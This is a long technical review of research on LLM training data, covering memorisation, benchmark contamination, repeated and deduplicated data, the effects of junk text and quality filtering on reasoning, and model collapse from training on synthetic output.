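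Other tests give false positives even more easily. One method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. By this test, Llama 2 had memorised a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The extreme case is asking a model to "repeat after me". Models copy seen and unseen text equally well, so success is not evidence of memorisation.

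*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise from 0.1 to 10 per cent of their training sequences, depending on the model, the data and the method.

The best evidence on what makes models memorise text comes from experiments in which researchers inserted chosen text into the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, between 0 and 256 times each, into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Memorisation depended on how often a text occurred relative to the size of the whole training set. Models memorised the same text better when it was part of 100 billion tokens than when it was part of 500 billion. They could also forget text that occurred only early in training.

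### What leaked test questions are worth

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how much models gain from leaked test questions by planting some from seven multiple-choice and similar benchmarks in the training text. The models had about 20 training tokens per parameter. Their accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Parameters | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
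|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

A few copies are enough for a model to pick the right answer from some alternatives, but it needs more to write out a whole solution from memory. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a set of competition problems. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum.

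When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the scores fell back to practically zero. Like the table learner in the addition example, these models had memorised answers instead of learning a method. Sampling at a temperature of 1 also cut the score of models that had seen 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40, because one badly sampled token can derail a memorised solution.

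Training on new text can erase the advantage a model gains from seeing questions repeatedly. Bordt and colleagues trained a small model on some questions 144 times early on, then continued training it on new text. After about 100 new tokens per parameter, it did no better on those questions than on others. A leak of test questions early in a long training run may therefore not matter much.

Some models can still recite leaked test questions at the end of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models, which are models with no fine-tuning for chat. After answering one question from HumanEval, a programming test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in their original order, with their solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble". It recited 96 per cent of the test in this way.

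If every recited item counts as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and it drops from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base loses only 1.5 points. This scoring is deliberately harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. The detected leaks therefore raised ERNIE's average by at most 16.6 points.

Public benchmarks are not necessarily spoiled by memorisation. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to prompts and measured how sharply the performance of eight code models dropped, because such changes should easily disrupt a memorised answer. Defects4J, a set of software bugs that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data, had sensitivity scores of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other bug-fixing tests. The models seem not to rely on memorised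 answers for Defects4J, whether or not they saw those answers in training. High scores are harder to interpret, because small prompt changes also easily lower the performance of a model that knows little about a subject.

### How many passes are safe?

Developers often train on the same text more than once because they don't have enough good text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured how much the extra passes contribute. If training on 1 billion tokens twice leaves a model as good as training on 1.9 billion fresh tokens would, each repeated token is worth 0.9 fresh tokens. In their experiments, a second pass was nearly as good as new text, with each repeated token worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens.

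The value falls with further passes. On average, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones after

passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

This comes to about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. It agrees fairly well with a rule of thumb from Muennighoff and colleagues, who found in 2023 that about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text.

Other researchers had reported that larger models tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong found that this is true only if all the models get the same text. With 1 billion tokens to learn from, a model with 127 million parameters kept improving for about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion for about 4. When the amount of text grew with the model, the best number stayed around four for ordinary web text. The cost of repetition depends mainly on

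z = (passes − 1) × parameters / distinct tokens

A billion-parameter model that sees 5 billion tokens four times has a z of 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, and the cost is tiny. The pool that did so much harm to the 800-million-parameter model has a z of nearly 800. (The formula can't be the whole story for such pools, since it doesn't predict that even more repeats do less harm.)

Showing a model each chunk of text several times in a row was also much worse than spreading the repeats throughout training. Repetition became harmful after fewer passes on code than on books. These models were all small and trained without weight decay, a common setting that discourages memorising by continually shrinking the parameters. Large models trained with it may tolerate more repetition.

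Repetition seems to have a different effect in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training models repeatedly on the same long chain-of-thought examples substantially improves their results.

### Remove the duplicates or repeat the good text?

Deduplication helps when many copies would otherwise crowd out different documents. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens chosen in different ways from the same filtered web collection. The model averaged 34.1 across 22 tasks when they kept groups of duplicates together, and 41.7 when they removed duplicates from the whole collection before choosing the training tokens.

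But picking documents at random from the original collection did better still, at 44.4. A random pick from such a large collection contains few duplicates, but it is more likely to include documents that had many copies, and these turned out to be better than average. People presumably copy good pages more often than bad ones. Keeping a single copy of every document that had at least seven raised the score to 45.8, although this threw away over 96 per cent of the collection. The number of copies is therefore useful for choosing documents, and developers lose this information if they deduplicate before they choose.

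When good text runs short, developers must choose between repeating it and adding worse text. Fang and colleagues found that training for ten passes over a strictly filtered collection worked better than one pass over a collection ten times larger that included it, provided they increased the weight decay. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found a similar result for German, where good text is scarcer. Even well beyond four passes, a model trained repeatedly on a dense selection still performed much better than one trained on new, randomly chosen text.

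Repeating filtered text helps only up to a point. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), the strict filter kept less than 2.5 per cent of the raw text, and training on that text 32 times gave worse results than training once on everything. A looser filter with fewer passes would probably have beaten both. Mohri and colleagues started with only 670 million tokens, and a strict filter left about 14 million (2.1 per cent). With little computing power, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. As they trained larger models for longer, it overtook every filtered version, because the models had less and less left to learn from the filtered text.

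## Does junk text damage reasoning, and does filtering it out help?

Junk text can damage reasoning, but the clearest cases come from taking a model that has already been trained and training it further on almost nothing but junk. When the number of training tokens is fixed, filtering junk out of web text usually raises test scores. Large models that train for long enough can learn something even from text that filters reject. "Junk" here mostly means trivial text, though some researchers also count clickbait, spam and falsehoods.

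### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, took four models already trained to follow instructions, trained them further on posts from Twitter (now X), and then tested their reasoning. The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three of Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion. The extra training used only about 1.2 million tokens, while the open model Olmo 3 was pretrained on almost five million times as much text.

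The researchers defined junk in two ways:

- Engagement junk is short and popular: under 30 tokens, with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts for comparison are over 100 tokens long and got no response at all.
- Content junk is whatever a GPT model classified as junk after reading it, including conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and boasts about holidays. The control posts are those it judged accurate and thoughtful.

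After training on the tweets, every model went through instruction tuning on 5,000 examples from Alpaca so that it would still answer questions in the expected form. The original models got the same tuning.

The main reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 hard multiple-choice questions from school science exams. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The original Llama 3 scored 77.2 per cent. After training on different mixtures of junk and control posts, it scored:

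| Share of junk in the posts | Engagement junk (%) | Content junk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 |

With 1,172 questions, chance alone moves a score near 70 per cent by about 1.3 points. The 14.9-point drop for engagement junk is much too large to be due to chance, and scores fall steadily as the share of junk rises. At 20 per cent junk, however, there is no clear effect.

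Text classed as junk for its content, such as conspiracy theories and spam, did no visible harm until it made up all of the training text. A model trained on 80 per cent junk and 20 per cent good posts scored slightly higher than the original model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad content gradually damages a model.

Llama 3 was also the most sensitive of the four models. Compared with control posts, engagement junk lowered the Qwen models' scores by 3.9 to 6.7 points, and content junk lowered them by 0.3 to 2.6 points. Greater size didn't obviously help. Engagement junk lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's score on ARC-Challenge without a chain of thought from 57.8 to 52.7, while the 8-billion version fell from 47.5 to 41.6 on the same test. The researchers report no control run for the larger model, so some of its loss may have other causes.

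The study became famous partly for its claims about personality. Fortune (2025) reported that junk brought out psychopathy and narcissism in the models. Llama 3's psychopathy score on a multiple-choice test rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after engagement junk, but the harmless control posts also raised it, to 39.7. The two larger Qwen models scored 1.1 and 2.1 after the same junk.

### How much of the harm comes from junk?

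Comparing junk with control posts exaggerates the harm that ordinary tweets would do, because the control posts come from the opposite extreme. In an October 2026 revision, Xing and colleagues therefore report two more comparisons with the same amount of text, one using random tweets and the other using C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages. The second test in the table, RULER, measures how well a model finds and combines information in a long text.

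| Extra training text for Llama 3 8B | ARC-Challenge, step by step (%) | RULER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

The model's score on the reasoning test fell 20.0 points after training on engagement junk and 10.6 points after training on clean web pages. So about half of the drop also occurs with clean text. A likely reason is that further training on any raw text undoes some of the fine-tuning that taught the model to answer questions well. The other half seems to come from the junk.

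On RULER's long-text tests, by contrast, C4 did little damage, while random tweets did most of the damage that engagement junk did. The damage therefore seems to come from tweets in general. Tweets are too short to give a model practice in using information from much earlier in a text, which may be the cause, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the parameters. At a tenth of the main experiment's rate, engagement junk left Llama 3 only 1.2 points below its original score on ARC-Challenge without a chain of thought. At ten times the main rate, the model scored 25.2 per cent on the same test, about what it would get by guessing among four options. But at that rate even the control posts reduced its RULER score to 40.3. At all three rates, junk was worse than control posts.

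Duplicated text can't explain the difference, because exact duplicates made up 5.1 per cent of the engagement junk and 14.1 per cent of its control posts. The junk's vocabulary was also about as varied as that of the control posts.

### Lost ability or a habit of short answers?

The damaged models mostly failed by thought-skipping, which means leaving out some or all of the reasoning before an answer. Xing and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to sort Llama 3's wrong answers by type. Answers with no reasoning were by far the most common type after training on engagement junk. They were also the most common type after training on control posts, but Llama 3 gave fewer wrong answers in that case.

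This could mean that the model lost some of its ability to reason, or that it kept the ability but picked up a habit of answering briefly, as people do on Twitter. In the second case, the model would be echoing the form of a tweet where the question calls for a worked answer.

Separate experiments on length and popularity show that brevity is only part of the cause. Training on short posts of any popularity lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 10.0 points compared with training on long posts. Training on popular posts of any length lowered it by 16.6 points compared with training on posts that got no response. The popular posts were about average in length, making up 2.84 per cent of the posts in the collection and 2.86 per cent of the tokens, and the posts with no response were, if anything, a little shorter.

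But this doesn't rule out that the model learned a habit from popular posts, which may state punchy conclusions without any argument, and that it does the same at any length. The types of failure suggest it did. After training on short posts, Llama 3 got 402 questions wrong, about 120 of them without writing any reasoning. After training on posts that were both short and popular, it got 501 wrong, about 375 without any reasoning. The researchers also found that engagement junk was angrier, more negative and more often about the writer than the control posts, but they can't say whether any of these properties caused the harm.

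Some of the damage looks like lost ability. Llama 3 scored 4.6 points lower after training on engagement junk than on control posts even when it answered ARC-Challenge questions directly, with no reasoning to skip. In another comparison on the same questions, the gap between junk and control grew from 5.2 points before instruction tuning to 7.1 after it. On RULER, however, the gap shrank from 51.1 points to 19.2, so the model's main problem there had been following instructions.

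Direct answers are an imperfect measure of ability, though. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 51.7 per cent on the easy ARC questions after training on engagement junk, compared with 75.0 after training on control posts. Yet the same junk-trained model got 86.4 per cent of the hard questions right when it reasoned step by step. The original model scored 68.1 on the easy questions, less than the 77.2 it scored after training on 80 per cent junk. The test seems to measure partly how well a model handles the format.

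The attempted repairs don't show whether junk text damaged Llama 3's ability to reason or only made it skip steps. In one, Llama 3 criticised its own answers and tried again. It skipped fewer steps but made even more mistakes, which suggests that the problem went beyond a habit of skipping steps. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism instead, step-skipping fell to about its original level after six rounds. This doesn't prove that Llama 3's ability was intact, because GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical errors.

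The researchers also tried to repair the model by increasing the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The model still scored 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge. They conclude that the damage is deeply ingrained. However, their figures imply that the examples averaged only about 120 tokens each, including the question, and answers that short are unlikely to teach a model to stop answering too briefly.

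Training on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 helped even less. This is also weak evidence that the damage is permanent, because C4 had lowered an undamaged model's score by more than 10 points and so was unlikely to fully restore a damaged one.

A better test would be to train the damaged models briefly on worked solutions. Sheikh (2026) did this in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* with a model that had lost its reasoning ability for a different reason. Sheikh trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. One version saw a few hundred solutions about eight times each, and another saw many more solutions once each. Both solved about 95 per cent of new problems. After a single pass of ordinary instruction tuning, the first version fell to 86.0 per cent, while the second did not change. Harsher further training reduced the first version to 59.3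 per cent or lower.

Five updates of reasoning training restored almost all of the lost performance, and so did brief training on the format of a reasoned answer, with almost no mathematics in it. Five updates are far too few to teach a model competition mathematics, so the ability must have survived. If the same treatment worked on Llama 3 after its training on tweets, it would show that most of "brain rot" is a habit, but Xing and colleagues didn't try it. On the present evidence, the most likely explanation for brain rot seems to be a strong habit combined with a smaller loss of ability.

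### How a quality filter works

Developers often use the quality classifiers described in the first section to remove junk before pretraining. Nait Saada and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose the reference set. One example is OpenOrca, which contains three million questions with answers written by language models.
2. Run the documents through a small model that converts each one into a list of 384 numbers. Similar documents get similar lists.
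3. Train the classifier on equal numbers of lists from the reference set and the web.
4. Score a sample of the web documents to find the cut-off. To keep a tenth of the web text, for example, choose the score that one document in ten exceeds.
5. Discard every web document below the cut-off and train the language model on the rest.

The developers of GPT-3 used a classifier like this in 2020, and the developers of PaLM and Llama later did the same. GPT-3's developers favoured pages with high scores but set no strict cut-off. The survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) explains that developers who sampled this way deliberately let some poorer pages through to offset the classifier's biases.

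### What filtering gains

The fairest test of a filter gives every model the same number of tokens and changes only where they come from. For *AQL-Lite* (2026), researchers continued the training of an existing model on a billion tokens of Arabic web text. They measured its average score on four Arabic tests:

| Extra training text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.91 |
| Raw web text | 66.80 |
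| After cleaning and simple rules | 67.45 |
| After the full filtering process | 70.31 |

Raw web text did negligible harm, although there was about 800 times as much of it as there was tweet text in the brain rot experiment. The training recipes differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that training on an ordinary web crawl is much less harmful than training on viral posts.

Full filtering raised the average score across four tests by 3.51 points over raw text. Three quarters of this gain came from one test, AlGhafa, which rose by 10.52 points. The other three rose by 0.77 to 1.71. The last filtering stage combined a quality filter with deduplication and a preference for Modern Standard Arabic, so the quality filter's own contribution is unknown.

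Filtering also helps models trained from scratch. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models of several sizes, built like Google's Gemma 3, on 172 billion tokens from three well-known web collections. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random sample of the same collections.

A filter can also help by keeping more good text. *CuraWeb* (2026) compares a full filtering process, which includes a trained model, with one that uses only fixed rules. Test scores were similar, but the full process kept twice as much good text.

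Nait Saada and colleagues studied why classifier filters work. They trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller selections from a huge web collection, each large enough to avoid repeating text during training. Scores on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the science exam, generally rose as the selection became stricter.

With most reference sets, stricter selection made the models better at predicting the reference set only up to a point, and then made them worse. The strictest selections based on OpenOrca produced models that predicted OpenOrca less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text. This counts against the obvious explanation for why filtering helps, that the selected pages resemble the good reference set, because training on such pages should also have made the models better at predicting that set.

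This happens because the scoring formula also raises a page's score for being unlike the rest of the web. Pages of a kind that is common both on the web and in the reference set get mediocre scores. The classifier therefore favours the part of the reference set least like ordinary web text, which happened to be the part closest to the exam questions.

An experiment with two rounds of filtering confirms that a filter can improve on its own reference set. The researchers first used OpenOrca to select the best 20 per cent of the web text, which was enough to train a model without repeating any of it. That model scored 50.1 per cent. They then used that selection as a new reference set and kept only the top 1 per cent of the filtered text. A model trained on this scored 53.8 per cent.

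These gains are weaker evidence of better reasoning than they seem. Most of the tests are multiple-choice questions that reward knowledge at least as much as reasoning. The best ARC-Easy scores also came from using ARC-Easy itself as the reference set, which in effect means selecting web pages that resemble the test. This is a sensible way to prepare a model for school science questions, but it gives little reason to expect better results on other kinds of problems.

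### When a filter removes too much

Strict filters can leave text that is too uniform. When Nait Saada and colleagues used a collection of mathematical web pages as the reference set, ARC-Easy scores first rose and then dipped as the selection narrowed. They suggest that the remaining pages were too specialised. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier experiment, by Leo Gao in 2021, in which aggressive filtering made GPT-like models worse at a wide range of tasks. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) warns that classifiers may also throw out good text in dialect or colloquial language.

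Mohri and colleagues give a simple model of when a filter improves a model's answers. Suppose a language model answers a question by a weighted vote among the training documents that bear on it. A share p of the vote supports the correct answer. The filter keeps a fraction c of the correct documents and a fraction w of the wrong ones. The share for the correct answer then becomes

new share = p × c / [p × c + (1 − p) × w]

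Suppose p, the share of correct documents, is 0.6. If a filter keeps 40 per cent of the correct documents and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, the share rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.04), or about 0.86. If it keeps 1 per cent of both, the share stays at 0.6. A strict filter that selects for polished writing could even lower the share, because many of the correct documents may be scruffy forum posts. If it keeps 1 per cent of the wrong documents but only 0.5 per cent of the correct ones, the share falls to about 0.43, and the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one.

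A filter helps only if it keeps correct documents at a higher rate than wrong ones, and it can't help much if nearly all the documents are correct. Mohri and colleagues searched for web pages related to exam questions in subjects such as astronomy and medical genetics, and had a GPT-5 model judge them. Most pages neither supported nor contradicted the correct answer, but pages that supported it were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it. The check was small and covered subjects chosen for their rare keywords, but it suggests that false statements are a minor part of what quality filters remove.

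Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether one text is better than another. They call text A better than text B if a model trained on A predicts B more accurately than a model trained on B does. This can happen when A is so much easier to learn from that it makes up for the difference in subject. They tried the test on training sets that included documents with their tokens in random order. Models trained on sets with fewer scrambled documents mostly did better, even at predicting sets with more of them. They found no such pattern in training sets selected by a quality classifier. The pages a classifier rejects therefore differ from the ones it keeps, but they aren't bad in the way scrambled text is.

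### When bad text helps

Filtering has a clear advantage when the number of tokens is fixed, because every junk page takes the place of a better one. This reason no longer applies if developers have run out of good text, because junk is then added to the good text rather than replacing it.

As the previous section explained, models with at least 330 million parameters in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues eventually did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters did better throughout on most of the filtered versions. The strictest filter had left very little text, which might have made the comparison unfair, so the researchers repeated it with about seven times as much text from that filter. Training on the unfiltered text still gave better results.

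They then added deliberate junk to the unfiltered text. One kind was random strings such as "hqovl" and "bdwws". Small models did worse with these added, but the difference shrank as the models grew. The other kind was extra web pages with their words in random order. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled pages than without them, even when shuffled pages outnumbered normal ones several times over. At the most extreme ratio, eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, the model hadn't caught up with the one trained without shuffled pages by the end of training, but it was still improving.

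A model can learn which words are related even from shuffled text. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" destroys the sentence, but "France" and "Paris" still appear in the same document.

The model also has to keep the shuffled pages from spoiling its normal writing, which it can do by recognising them from their first few words and treating them as a separate kind of text. In support of this, the advantage of shuffled pages disappeared when the researchers measured only how well the model predicted the first token of a document, which has no earlier words before it. Separating good text from bad takes capacity, which would explain why junk hurts small models more. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a very simple network with one linear hidden layer. The network can learn several unrelated tasks without interference if it is large enough, but does worse on some of them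 if it is too small.

A model that trains on a mixture can learn that tweets are one kind of writing among several, but one that trains only on junk has nothing to compare it with. This may be why such a small amount of good text was enough to protect Llama 3 from content junk. It is also a reason to expect junk to do less harm in pretraining, where it is always mixed with other text, than in a later stage that contains only junk.

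Few developers can train models long enough to do without filtering yet. The more text there is, the longer a model has to train before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. For a model with a billion parameters, this took about one pass through a collection of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. For a full web archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake one standard filtered version at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs. They measured mainly how well the models predicted text, along with a few easy multiple-choice tests, so the effect on harder reasoning is unknown. They also expect false text to have a different effect, since a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that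 falsehood.

Developers often filter out toxic text along with the five kinds of low-quality data described earlier, but some of it can be useful. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. A moderate amount of 4chan raised the models' scores on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. Because the amount of C4 stayed the same, the models with the most 4chan also had 28 per cent more training text, which may account for some of the gain.

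The 4chan posts made the models more toxic but also easier to correct. The researchers found the directions in a model's internal state associated with toxic text, and pushed the state away from them while the model wrote. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the score of a model trained only on C4 fell from 41.4 to 36.3 with a gentle push. The score of a model whose training text was 10 per cent 4chan fell from 49.5 to 16.3, and that model predicted ordinary text almost as well as the other did. With too few toxic examples, a model seems to store the idea of toxicity mixed up with other ideas, which makes it hard to suppress without disturbing them. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan made up more than 10 per cent of the training text.

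## What happens when models are trained on the output of other models?

A model trained on another model's unchecked output learns that model's errors, and learns from text that is less varied than the original. If this is repeated many times, with each model trained only on its predecessor's output, the errors accumulate and the variety gradually disappears. Researchers call this model collapse. Keeping the original data in the training mix prevents the worst effects, and checking the output first can make it good training data. Very few of the experiments on training with model output measured reasoning.

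### How rare things disappear

Suppose that one sentence in a collection of 1,000 sentences about birds mentions the kakapo, a flightless parrot.

1. A model learns the frequencies perfectly, so it gives the kakapo a probability of 1 in 1,000.
2. The model writes 1,000 new sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the kakapo is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.
3. If none does, the next model never sees the kakapo and can't write about it, and neither can any model after that.

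The kakapo might instead turn up three times in the new sentences, but that would only delay its disappearance. A bird that drops out of the collection can't return, so the variety shrinks until only one kind of sentence is left. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that each kind's chance of being the last one left equals its share of the original data.

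Real language models give some probability to things they have never seen, so they lose rare birds like the kakapo less abruptly. But they also add errors, because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and training may not find the best settings. Decoding can add to the problem too. In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out that methods like greedy decoding favour probable text, so even a perfect model would write too much about common birds.

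### The Gaussian case

The loss of variety is easiest to calculate when the model is a bell curve (a Gaussian) with a mean and a variance σ², which measures its spread. Each generation draws n numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. The new mean is the average of the numbers, and the new variance is their average squared distance from the new mean.

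This variance comes out slightly too small. The numbers lie at an average squared distance of σ² from the true mean. But their own average sits in the middle of them, and it misses the true mean by a squared distance of σ²/n on average. The expected new variance is therefore

σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

and after t generations it is σ² × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ. With n = 100, each generation loses 1 per cent, and after 100 generations 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, is left.

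That figure is an average over many chains of models, raised by a few whose variance happened to grow. A typical chain keeps only about 13 per cent of its original variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but a typical chain still keeps only about 36 per cent after 100 generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance eventually goes to zero.

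The mean also drifts, since each generation starts from a slightly wrong one. By the same theorem, the expected distance between the original data and the latest curve grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, observe that this growth comes entirely from the drifting mean, not from the loss of rare cases.

Larger samples slow all of this down greatly. With a million numbers per generation, the expected variance falls by only 0.01 per cent in 100 generations. Common words should therefore be at little risk, since they occur millions of times in any web collection. Information about the kakapo may be at more risk, because the relevant sample size is the number of documents that mention it.

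### The jackrabbit experiment

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse famous with a paper in *Nature* in July 2024. Their language model was Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters and was already small at the time. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on the test articles from 115 to 34. Then they gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the training set and had it write the next 64. They trained the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process.

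In one version, later models were trained on no original text. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits. The model trained on real articles also made an error, dating an 18th-century church to the late 19th century.

The average damage was milder than the jackrabbit example suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues read the paper's graphs as showing that perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. In the other version of the experiment, where each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance got only slightly worse.

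The jackrabbits look like the loops described earlier, so the researchers tested whether repetition caused the collapse by heavily penalising repeated tokens while the models produced text. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, because the penalty pushed the models into improbable wording that the next generation learned from.

The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the results worse. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most probable one overall, so it removes rare wording by design, in addition to the rare wording lost by chance.

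### Replacing data or adding to it

In the bird sentences, the bell curve and the main *Nature* experiment, each generation's data replaces the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if the old data is kept. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new set of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it.

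With replacement, the loss on real stories rose from one generation to the next in every setup, and faster when the models wrote at a low temperature. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. The accumulating models also trained for longer because they had more data, which may explain the improvements. But more data alone wasn't enough. When the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large, purely synthetic set, the models still got worse, only more slowly. (TinyStories is itself the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real data" here just means data from outside the chain.)

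A simple model explains the difference. Suppose each generation estimates a set of numbers from a batch of noisy data, and the noise in one batch causes a squared error of 1. If the next generation sees only data produced from that estimate, it inherits the error and adds another 1, so the error after n generations is n. If it keeps all the earlier batches, the newest batch is only one nth of the data. Its noise shifts the estimate by one nth as much, which adds only 1/n² to the squared error. The total is then

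1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the error has a fixed upper limit of this kind for linear models. The approximate errors, when batches are large, are:

| Data for the latest model | 1 generation | 10 generations | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Synthetic only, n times as much in generation n | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
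| Original data and all synthetic batches | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Original data only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that accumulation avoids collapse, but in this simple model the synthetic batches still increase the error. A model that ignored them would have an error of 1, and a hundred batches of real data would reduce the error to 0.01.

The limit also depends on the kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a similar result for maximum likelihood in general, under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. But it constructs artificial cases in which accumulation doesn't prevent collapse, which happens arbitrarily fast. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with face images, accumulation only slowed the decline. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to vary in details such as glasses.

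### Which case is closer to practice?

Developers keep old web data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first three generations of Llama on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens, so the collections grow, presumably with both human and synthetic text. Schaeffer and colleagues go further and argue that the most alarming predictions rest on conditions no leading developer would create. They presented an updated version, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*, at a major machine-learning conference in 2026.

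A developer with a fixed computing budget can't train on all the data that has accumulated, so accumulation isn't an exact description either. *Collapse or Thrive* tested this case by letting the data accumulate but training each generation on a sample of fixed size. The models gradually got worse. The share of new text written by people is also falling. According to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), Pew found that more than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship.

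Some theorists think even a little synthetic data is harmful. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Context Collapse* (2026) puts the harmful share as low as 0.1 per cent, while Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, who cite the same work, put it at 1 per cent.

Much of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, and Dohmatob's is about how much a model gains from more data. Suppose someone wants to estimate an average whose true value is 100, but 1 per cent of the data comes from a faulty source centred on 110. As they collect more data, their estimate will approach 100.1 instead of 100. This can count as collapse under Dohmatob's definition because more data won't bring the estimate to the true value, but it doesn't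 under Gerstgrasser's because the error never grows.

The evidence so far suggests that a runaway decline in pretraining is unlikely as long as developers keep their old collections. A slow loss of rare material is much more plausible, and Schaeffer and colleagues also take that risk seriously. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic, predicting collapse within a few generations if each one gets too little fresh real data. Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told the computing magazine CACM (2025) that developers should watch for collapse but that it is not an imminent disaster.

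### One real data point

In May 2026, King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* reported that a single data point from the outside world could prevent collapse "in all cases". The result, published in *Physical Review Letters*, covers exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models defined by a limited set of parameters, but not language models.

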